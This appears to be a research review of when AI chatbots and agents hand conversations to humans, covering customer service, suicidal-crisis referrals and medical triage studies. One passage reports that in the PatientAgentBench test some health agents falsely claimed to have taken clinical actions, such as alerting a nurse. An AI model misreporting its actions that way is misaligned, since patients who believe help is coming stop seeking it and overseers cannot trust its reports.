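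The company didn't randomize why customers got in touch, but the experiment does show how much the suggestions helped agents with different customers. Overall, the suggestions raised customers' final sentiment by about 0.45 points. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the improvement was larger when customers started out more negative. This held even after the researchers excluded customers who started out so positive that they had little room to improve. So better help can still work when a customer is in a bad mood at the start of the human's part of the chat.

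Repeat complaints are the closest match to a second failure. The suggestions improved these customers' final sentiment by an estimated 0.26 points, compared with about 0.41 for customers who wanted to cancel a subscription. The estimate for repeat complaints was not significantly different from the 0.32 gain in the baseline group of other inquiries, so the Harvard article overstates the result when it says that sentiment barely improved for repeat complaints.

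The appendices give a plausible reason why repeat complaints might be hard to repair. With AI help, agents gave these customers more information but hardly any more solutions. In one case, a customer kept getting the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new fulfillment center. The agent could explain the cause and offer credit, but the customer replied that this was not a solution and asked what the company would do about the cause. Reaching the agent sooner would not have fixed the deliveries.

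Among chats without AI suggestions, customers with repeat complaints also finished significantly lower than the baseline group, by 0.34 points, after the researchers accounted for initial sentiment and the kinds of replies customers received. This suggests that an earlier failure can do harm that similar replies don't repair, although repeat complaints may also have been about worse problems.

The pattern was different when the chatbot had failed to understand the customer. If the human who took over replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped to rebuild trust and improved sentiment. These delays came between messages after the handoff, so the finding isn't a reason to leave people with a failing chatbot for longer. But it does show that the best reply speed can depend on what went wrong.

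The agents also used the AI's suggestions slightly less often after such a misunderstanding, by about 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and Narayandas couldn't tell whether this was because the agents trusted the AI less after seeing a bot fail or because they thought the customer would trust it less.

*Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, a 2023 field experiment by a different team that included L. Wang and N. Huang, tested an AI that spoke with callers. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the AI reduced complaints in some cases, but when it failed to recognize what callers said, more of them wanted a human and their outcomes got worse. This is evidence that the kind of failure matters to real customers, but it doesn't show whether transferring them sooner would have helped.

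### How far delay and type can be separated

The effects of delay and type of failure are hard to separate on Taobao, partly because of how the monitors worked. The intention monitor could raise an alert as soon as a customer asked for something outside the AI's range, but the sentiment monitor could raise one only once the customer sounded frustrated, which usually takes a few bad answers. Emotional escalations were therefore likely to come later, whatever effect the delay had.

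Delay can also turn one type of failure into another. In the refund chat, a worker stepped in while the customer was only puzzled. If the AI had kept insisting there was no issue, the customer might have become angry and set off the sentiment monitor. The same misunderstanding would then have counted as an emotional escalation. In a case like that, the delay causes the frustration, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two did the damage.

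The published averages allow a rough test of whether delay alone explains the results. The AI had handled about 2.9 rounds before a technical escalation and 6.7 before an emotional one. If each extra round did equal harm, the difference between the two types would imply that each one lowered the rating by about 0.24 points and raised retrials by about 1.5 percentage points.

Human-initiated escalations came after about 3.6 rounds. On this assumption, their ratings should have fallen by about 0.18 points and their retrials should have risen by about 1.5 percentage points. Ratings actually fell by 0.52 points, and retrials fell by 3.2 percentage points. The gap between predicted and actual results is within the margin of error for ratings, but probably too large to be chance for retrials. Customers seem to have been less happy than expected from the delay, but more likely to have had their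 problem solved.

So delay measured in rounds doesn't explain everything. The workers' choice of chats may account for the difference, or the harm may not grow evenly from round to round. For example, three poor answers might do little harm before a fourth makes the chat go wrong.

Alibaba's existing records could provide a better test. Some customers must have changed their request late in a chat, after the AI had handled many rounds without upsetting them. If workers repaired these late technical escalations as well as the early ones, delay by itself does little harm. If customers rated the late ones much lower, more time with the AI does harm even when nobody is angry. The matched sample has 4,879 technical escalations, which should include enough late ones to compare.

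The same comparison among emotional escalations would be harder to interpret, because a customer who gets angry in round 3 probably differs from one who gets angry in round 8. Only a trial that randomized when the handoff happens could properly account for that difference.

For now, the case for earlier handoffs is strongest when the AI is causing the problem, for example by repeatedly misreading a request. Each further round gives the customer another reason to be annoyed, and a human can stop that by stepping in. The case is weaker when the cause lies outside the conversation, as with the wrong deliveries. An earlier handoff would save that customer some time, but the human would still need a way to fix the deliveries.

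## What happens when a chatbot passes on someone in a suicidal crisis?

Every AI chat on Taobao had a human worker responsible for it from the start, but a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT normally has nobody ready to take over. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, where trained people talk with people in distress. The user then has to call or text the line.

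Mistakes can also do far more harm here, because a suicidal person who gets no help may die, while a Taobao customer can come back the next day. Someone who takes a crisis line's number may never call, or may give up while waiting, and the chatbot's operator would have no way of knowing. The referral itself can also hurt, because a person who has just confided something for the first time may feel rejected when the chatbot tells them to talk to someone else.

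NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died by suicide. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but at first attributed this to her job search. One case can't show whether a firmer referral would have saved her. But she had described the danger only in the chat, so nobody else could act on it unless she or the software alerted them.

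### Ways to pass someone on

The simplest way to pass someone on is to show a hotline number. This is a referral, which becomes a handoff only when the person makes contact and someone answers. Any chatbot can do it, but it leaves all the effort to the person. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists reviewed seven older chatbots and found that only three had given a specific number to call. Two of those gave it two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, as plain text that the user would have to type into a phone.

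A direct connection removes that step. The chatbot can offer a button that starts a call or a text conversation, or the operator can have its software send the chat to its own crisis staff. The person may still have to wait in a queue.

In a warm transfer, the chatbot would keep talking until a counselor joined. That could help someone likely to leave during the wait, but the crisis line would have to accept such transfers and signal when a counselor picked up.

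The operator can also alert a third party, such as a relative or the emergency services. An alert may bring help to someone who would never call a hotline. But it takes the decision to involve others away from that person, unless they agreed beforehand, and people who fear an alert may tell the chatbot less.

### Do people use the help they are offered?

Some of the best evidence on this question dates from 2017, before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested an automated message that addressed people's reasons for not contacting a crisis service. They tested it on Koko, an app co-founded by Morris where people posted about stressful situations and other users replied.

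The app randomly assigned 39,450 users to two groups as they signed up. Software scanned their posts for signs of serious, imminent harm, and three trained moderators decided the unclear cases. Together they flagged 1,580 users, who all received a list of crisis services.

The control group then kept using the app as usual. The treatment group rated how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8 percent chose "very likely". The others saw a menu of common reasons for holding back, with a short answer to each. Someone who feared that a hotline would send the police, for example, could read that this happens in less than 1 percent of cases. People could choose more than one reason. The most common was "I just want to chat", which 53 percent chose, while 43 percent didn't want the police called and 31 percent felt that their thoughts were too intense.

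When the app followed up some hours later, 48.9 percent of respondents in the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8 percent of respondents in the control group. The margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 7.6 points, so the message probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Only 41 percent of the flagged users answered the follow-up. If none of the others contacted a service, the rates fall to 20.5 and 16.1 percent. The researchers also relied on self-reports and couldn't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of asking people how likely they were to seek help.

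About a third of the flagged users told the app they were not in crisis or had posted about someone else. Yet more than 40 percent of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Some may have been seeking help for a friend, but the result is a reason not to drop the subject as soon as a person says they are fine.

Koko's software is now obsolete, and in testing it caught only 64 percent of crisis posts. The idea of addressing people's reasons for not using crisis services has held up better. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tool from members of the same research group that does this in real time with if-then rules. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a Dutch trial of a similar message for people with severe suicidal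 thoughts who had taken an online self-test.

Reaching a crisis line can help people in a suicidal crisis. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) cites interviews with 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line, in which nearly 83 percent of the suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. The line had referred all 155 to a suicide prevention team, so they may not be typical.

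Crisis lines also refer people onward, and some people drop out at that stage too. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* cites a study of 376 callers to the US Lifeline, in which 44 percent of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counselors referred to mental health care used it. A person who starts with a chatbot may therefore have to follow through on two referrals before seeing a clinician.

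### The wait for a human

A referral can also fail because nobody answers. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts in 2020. It also reports that the National Alliance on Mental Illness HelpLine tripled its staff between 2019 and 2021 and still had a dropped-call rate as high as 25 percent. The Lifeline has since become 988, and these figures may no longer hold. They also don't show why callers gave up or what happened to them afterward.

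Many services answer messages in the order they arrive, so urgent ones can sit behind less urgent ones. Crisis Text Line instead used machine learning to move people at high risk up the queue. Their median wait fell from 8 minutes to 3, and their 75th-percentile wait fell from 35 minutes to 11. Ranking doesn't add counselors, though, so other people wait longer at busy times.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested a similar idea at a telehealth company with more than 200,000 patients. Patients could message their clinicians by chat, and some used it to ask for help in a crisis. The system first searched the messages for terms from a crisis list. A statistical model then scored the messages that contained a listed term, and the system sent likely crises to a team of specialists. Humans still reviewed every message that the system didn't flag.

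In October 2022, the system processed 102,471 messages. On a typical day, half of the crisis messages reached a specialist within 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system, the average response took more than nine hours. Nearly all of the remaining wait came before the alert appeared, and specialists usually responded within about a minute of it.

The researchers compared response times before and after the launch without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. They also compared an average with medians, and a few very slow replies can raise an average a lot. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to account for a drop from nine hours to ten minutes. The study didn't measure what happened to the patients, so it can't show whether the faster response prevented any harm.

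The accuracy figures are slightly less certain. The paper reports that the system caught 97.5 percent of crises and that the list of terms screened out four of the crises the system missed. But a table in the same paper shows that the list screened out 28 crisis messages. If the table is right, the system missed at least 5 percent of crises.

The list missed phrases such as "tired of being alive", which a current language model would easily recognize. Researchers have also moved on to the harder task of identifying who is in immediate danger among people with suicidal thoughts. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* used chats from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service, to attempt this.

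Unlike most chatbot operators, this telehealth company had a crisis team that could open a patient's record and contact them. Its system shortened the wait for people who were already patients, but a shorter wait doesn't help someone who tells only a chatbot about their crisis and never contacts a service.

### What OpenAI and other companies do

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, that was roughly a million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate could change.

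If one in six of them contacted a crisis service, as in the lower estimate for Koko's control group, services around the world would receive about 170,000 contacts a week from ChatGPT users alone. Some of these people would have called anyway, but chatbot companies can't assume that crisis lines will be able to take everyone their chatbots refer.

ChatGPT refers users in the United States to 988, a crisis line they can call or text at any hour. It refers British users to Samaritans and people elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company was also considering a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute.

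In May 2026, OpenAI added a way to alert someone the user knows (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). An adult user can nominate another adult, who has to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no part of the chat.

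OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. That may be soon enough for someone whose distress has been building for weeks, but it is slow for someone about to act. ChatGPT therefore has to encourage the user to call a crisis line or emergency services in the meantime.

The feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user and that it didn't work in voice conversations. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in its focus groups had wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others, which could put them off naming anyone.

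Ni and Yang (2025) report in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit responses that may encourage self-harm and have rules for directing people to outside help.

Long conversations have been a particular weakness for chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer after many messages. Two months later, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

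OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about serious warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later chats. In internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate there, so it isn't clear how many failures remain.

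### Tests of referral over several turns

Chatbots now almost always refer people to outside help when the danger is explicit. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In 99.7 percent of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply.

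The scripted user then refused, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and kept refusing, up to ten times, as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots usually stopped after the first refusal. In all five pairs of older and newer versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

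A chatbot can keep referring someone to outside help without checking whether they are safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash often repeated the referral, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. The Claude models rarely recommended outside help after a refusal, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply.

Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal, only 2 percent asked what was stopping the user, as Koko's message had. The chatbots that stopped urging help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Training for people who may meet someone in a suicidal crisis teaches them to connect the person with help rather than become their main support.

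The user in these tests followed a fixed script and never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps, so app users may get different responses.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing conversation and emotional support, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when someone refuses the referral. Testing only the first reply would therefore miss most of the differences they found.

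The quality of the referral varies too. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The clinicians also listed what a good final reply should contain. Even when a model fully recognized the crisis, its reply left out at least one recommended step for getting help in 35.3 percent of cases.

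That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because 94.5 percent of the 200 incomplete responses the researchers examined offered some route to human help. So only about 2 percent of all the recognized crises ended with no such route at any point. More often, the guidance was too general, or the model had mentioned a service earlier but left it out of its last reply. However, the models did no better with users who were closer to acting than with those who were still thinking about suicide.

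Nearly all the longer conversations in this test had only three user messages. The researchers also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one model fail and succeeded in 18. But the researchers labeled each conversation as a whole, so the results don't show when the model first went wrong or when it should have referred the user.

### Refer early or keep talking?

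One argument for referring people immediately is that if the chatbot waits for a better time, they may leave without a number to call. A long chat also gives the chatbot more chances to make a mistake, and a person who finds the chat comforting may put off telling anyone else.

One argument for continuing to talk is that some people want only that. Half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat, and sending them elsewhere could end the only conversation they were willing to have. Human help may also be scarce. According to *Between Help and Harm*, nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants.

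Ni and Yang argue that ending an emotional conversation abruptly can itself do harm, because the person may feel ashamed or abandoned and be less willing to seek help again. They propose a gradual transition in which the chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the person's distress, offer a choice of next steps and help plan what to say to a helpline or a friend. They base this proposal on counseling theory and users' accounts, and present no trial of it.

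For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers. Participants rated examples of chatbots refusing to engage on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect, so they saw refusals as slightly harmful at first and about neutral later. Most of the examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit, which probably lowered the ratings.

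The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a chatbot can give a crisis line's number in its first reply and keep talking. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did this. After a user refused the referral, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82 percent of their replies. The two sides still disagree about how soon to raise the referral again, how hard to press, and whether the chatbot should ever end the conversation.

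When the danger is explicit, giving a crisis line number at once seems right, because it takes one sentence and lets the chatbot continue the conversation. If the person refuses, asking why is better than repeating the number or dropping the subject. The Koko trial supports asking why, but the effect was modest, and the trial used a prewritten menu that was much simpler than a conversation with a current chatbot.

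No published trial appears to have randomized when people are referred. Jaroszewski and colleagues randomized who received an extra message, but only after both groups had seen the crisis services. Nepal and colleagues say nobody has tested which way of continuing after a refusal best encourages people to seek help.

A trial could give every user a crisis line's number immediately and randomize whether the chatbot returned to the subject in its next reply or a few replies later. With users' consent, crisis lines could confirm who had made contact, which would be more reliable than asking them afterward.

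Expert judgment can't yet replace such a trial. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label conversations turn by turn, the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the final replies in the same conversations was 0.64.

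## How late can a medical conversation be escalated?

Unlike someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, someone who asks about a tight chest or a bad headache may not know they are in danger. An agent that answers health questions therefore has to triage, or judge how urgent a problem is, before it can decide whether to involve a clinician.

Escalation can come too late for two reasons. The illness may get worse however well the conversation is going, and because it started before the first message, the number of turns is a poor guide to how much time is left. The patient may also lose trust in the agent. Advice to go to the hospital helps only if the patient goes, and someone whom the agent has misunderstood three times may hang up or ignore the advice.

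For the first clock, simple arithmetic gives the latest useful moment for a handoff:

latest handoff = time by which treatment must start − (wait for a clinician + clinician's assessment + travel)

Suppose treatment has to start within 60 minutes, the wait for a nurse is 15 minutes, the nurse needs 10, and the hospital is 25 minutes away. The agent then has 10 minutes to hand over the conversation. If the wait grows to 30 minutes, a handoff to the nurse is too late even at the first message, and the agent should tell the patient to call an ambulance. In practice nobody knows the deadline before a diagnosis, so the agent has to allow for the most dangerous illness that plausibly fits the symptoms.

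### Under-triage and over-triage

The opposite of under-triage is over-triage, which means judging a case more urgent than it is. An agent can always reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. Imagine 1,000 callers, of whom 20 have an emergency, and two rules for handing callers to a nurse:

| | Strict rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies handed off | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
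| Emergencies missed | 4 | 1 |
| Other callers handed off | 49 of 980 | 196 of 980 |
| All handoffs | 65 | 215 |
| Callers sorted correctly | 94.7% | 80.3% |

The cautious rule finds three more emergencies but makes 147 more unnecessary handoffs, or 49 for each extra emergency. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each call, that is about eight hours of work per extra emergency found. Many people would accept that much work to save a life, but the extra calls also make the 19 callers with real emergencies wait longer.

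Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The strict rule sorts more callers correctly even though it misses four times as many emergencies, and an agent that never handed anyone off would be right 98 percent of the time.

The trade-off holds only for a fixed amount of information. A good question can reduce both errors at once, but asking it takes time.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, comments from friends or family, and obstacles to getting care. For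 each of the resulting 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians had set the correct answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent), advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged clearly nonurgent cases in 65 percent of responses, mostly by one level, but sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

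The 52 percent figure comes from just two illnesses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses in a separate test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so it clearly doesn't miss half of all emergencies.

The kind of error matters more than the rate. Anyone who recognizes a stroke knows it is an emergency, but the danger for the asthma patient was that his attack would get worse. He had used his inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health mentioned an early sign of failing breathing in its explanations, then discounted it because he wasn't yet severely ill. It based its advice on his condition at that moment and didn't account for how ill he might be by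 the next day.

A comment such as a friend saying it was nothing serious could also change the advice. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3 percent of responses with such a comment and 3.3 percent without one, though nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

### A same-day visit, unless it gets worse

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health commit to one level without asking any questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of the same cases to six other models and changed how the patient wrote and how the model could answer. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

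| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Everyday language | Free text | 50% |
| Everyday language | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers that counted as misses all told the patient to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The language models that scored the answers treated this as a visit within 24 to 48 hours because they were instructed to ignore conditional advice.

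Across all 60 cases, about 60 percent of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A physician rated most of the answers in a small sample as safe and disagreed with some of the original answer key. That weakens the case that current models are bad at recognizing emergencies.

A conditional answer doesn't settle whether the patient would be safe, because the patient still has to take the reading, understand it and act on it, possibly alone and short of breath. If the patient never takes the reading, sensible advice has the same result as under-triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the first message of what should have been a conversation.

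Models also still differ. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. Over-triage differed much less, at 5 to 7 percent of all responses, so the weaker models' higher under-triage wasn't just the result of a stricter threshold for escalation.

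Agents that can act for patients may also falsely claim to have taken clinical actions. Some did so in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of patient-facing health agents in which the share of cases that passed on clinical safety ranged from 56 to 99 percent. An agent that wrongly told a patient it had alerted a nurse would be worse than one that did nothing, because the patient would stop looking for help.

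### What patients leave out and what they ignore

Triage is harder with real people than with written cases. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

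When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. They were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the right course of action. In all four groups, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

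In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of the conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models had offered an average of 2.2 conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

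Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out important information. Seven of those participants supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never gave complete information. An agent that decides on the first message would often lack important facts, and waiting may not supply them, so it has to ask.

Wording could also matter a great deal. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain hemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

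These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second may be harder to fix, because it happens after the model has given the right answer. The participants also weren't ill. Fear could make real patients follow advice more readily or struggle to take it in.

### AMIE and the watching physician

Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE has had the closest human supervision of any system discussed here. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

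A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen, without the patient seeing them. The physician had to step in and stop it if any of four things happened:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress because of the AI;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to end the session.

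The physicians never had to stop a chat, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient during or after it. Two of these concerned how urgently the patient needed care, which is the judgment triage depends on. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency and found none. Another made clear when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation.

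None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. More importantly, clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether AMIE would send a real emergency to the hospital in time.

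The screening was also imperfect. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat left the study when it emerged that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on record. One had a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health concern, so an agent can't assume that the stated reason for a visit is the real one.

Brodeur and colleagues also analyzed AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each turn. In the chats where its final list was right, the list was already more accurate after the first turn than in the other chats, and it improved as the chat went on. In the other chats, more turns didn't help. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so rising confidence doesn't show that another question was worth the delay.

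Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after they chatted with AMIE, and most said they would use it again. But fewer than half rated it as honest and trustworthy. The patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have made them more willing to go along with it.

### Sign-off after the conversation

Having a physician watch every chat saves no physician time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. A version of AMIE took the history without giving the patient any diagnosis or treatment advice, then wrote up the case. A physician later reviewed it and decided what to tell the patient.

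The physicians approved AMIE's draft message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 percent of cases. The review took them about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. AMIE also asked about 64 percent of the warning signs that examiners wanted covered, compared with 40 and 52 percent for two groups of human clinicians working under the same unfamiliar restrictions.

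This arrangement suits a slow illness better than a fast one. More than a third of the warning signs never came up, so a physician who reads the transcript later won't find the patient's answers about them. A common edit was to add an escalation missing from the draft. In a real clinic, the patient would have been waiting until that edit was made, and the study didn't test how long a wait is safe.

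Other services fall between these two arrangements. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. That would catch a wrong answer about a rash in time, but might not catch one about a heart attack soon enough.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger trial with the virtual care company Included Health. Google says it has launched the study, but it hasn't yet reported results.

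### Voice agents that pass patients to nurses

Health services are already deploying AI agents without those results. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two thirds. Like a containment rate, this figure measures the nurses' workload, but it doesn't show whether any of the diverted callers needed a nurse sooner.

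Hippocratic AI's agents make routine calls to patients and pass some of them to nurses. In the company's paper *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) report that its main model alone had an escalation error rate of 7.4 percent on real patient conversations. The rate fell to 0.07 percent when more than thirty additional models checked the main model. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had a rate of 15 percent.

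The size of the improvement suggests that separate checks help a lot, but a single error rate combines missed escalations with unnecessary ones. If 0.07 percent means errors per call, and every error was a missed emergency, the system would miss 0.7 of the 20 emergencies in the earlier example. That would still be a very good result, although the figure comes from the company selling the system, and the calls are mostly low-risk.

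Voice calls also show how hard it is to track a patient's trust. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) studied follow-up calls to eye patients by a voice agent from the company Ufonia. About 59 percent of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but only one said it in frustration.

Like many voice agents, Ufonia's works from a transcript, which loses the tone of voice. When the researchers gave five AI models the transcripts of 39 frustrated one-word answers, each model recognized the frustration in only three or four. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized it in 23 when it could hear the recordings and was told to listen to the delivery. But overall, hearing the audio brought only a small and uncertain improvement for the better models, and some others did worse with it. The researchers also chose calls likely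 to contain frustration, so the results don't show how common it is.

An agent that reads only words can lose a patient's trust without any sign in the text. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using recordings as well as transcripts to check whether such agents identify the patients who need a human.

### Alerts on hospital wards

None of these studies shows that escalating earlier improves patients' health. The best evidence that it does comes from hospitals, where software scans patients' records for signs that they are about to get worse.

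*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated an automated warning system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. The system estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. When the risk passed a threshold, nurses working remotely reviewed the patient's record and, if necessary, contacted the hospital's rapid response team.

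The hospitals introduced the system one after another between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who reached the same threshold at hospitals that didn't have the system yet. After adjustment for other differences, patients in the alert group were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 22 percent).

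This comparison avoids the Taobao study's selection problem, because both groups of patients had reached the same level of risk. But Escobar and colleagues didn't randomly assign patients to the alerts, and care may have improved over those years for other reasons. They also tested the software, the nurses and the response teams together, and didn't vary how early the alerts came. The result supports acting on early warnings, but it can't show how much each extra hour of warning helps.

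A later evaluation was less conclusive. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, studied a Toronto hospital before and after it introduced alerts. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent of admissions on wards with alerts, and from 2.1 to 1.9 percent on wards without alerts. The margins of error are wide enough that the alerts may have made little difference.

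### From the ward to the conversation

The hospital alerts used patient records, not conversations. Staff measure a ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen repeatedly, so the software can detect a trend. A caller describes symptoms once, in their own words, and may leave out the most important one. A trend would help in a case like Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma example, where the urgency depended on how the attack was likely to progress.

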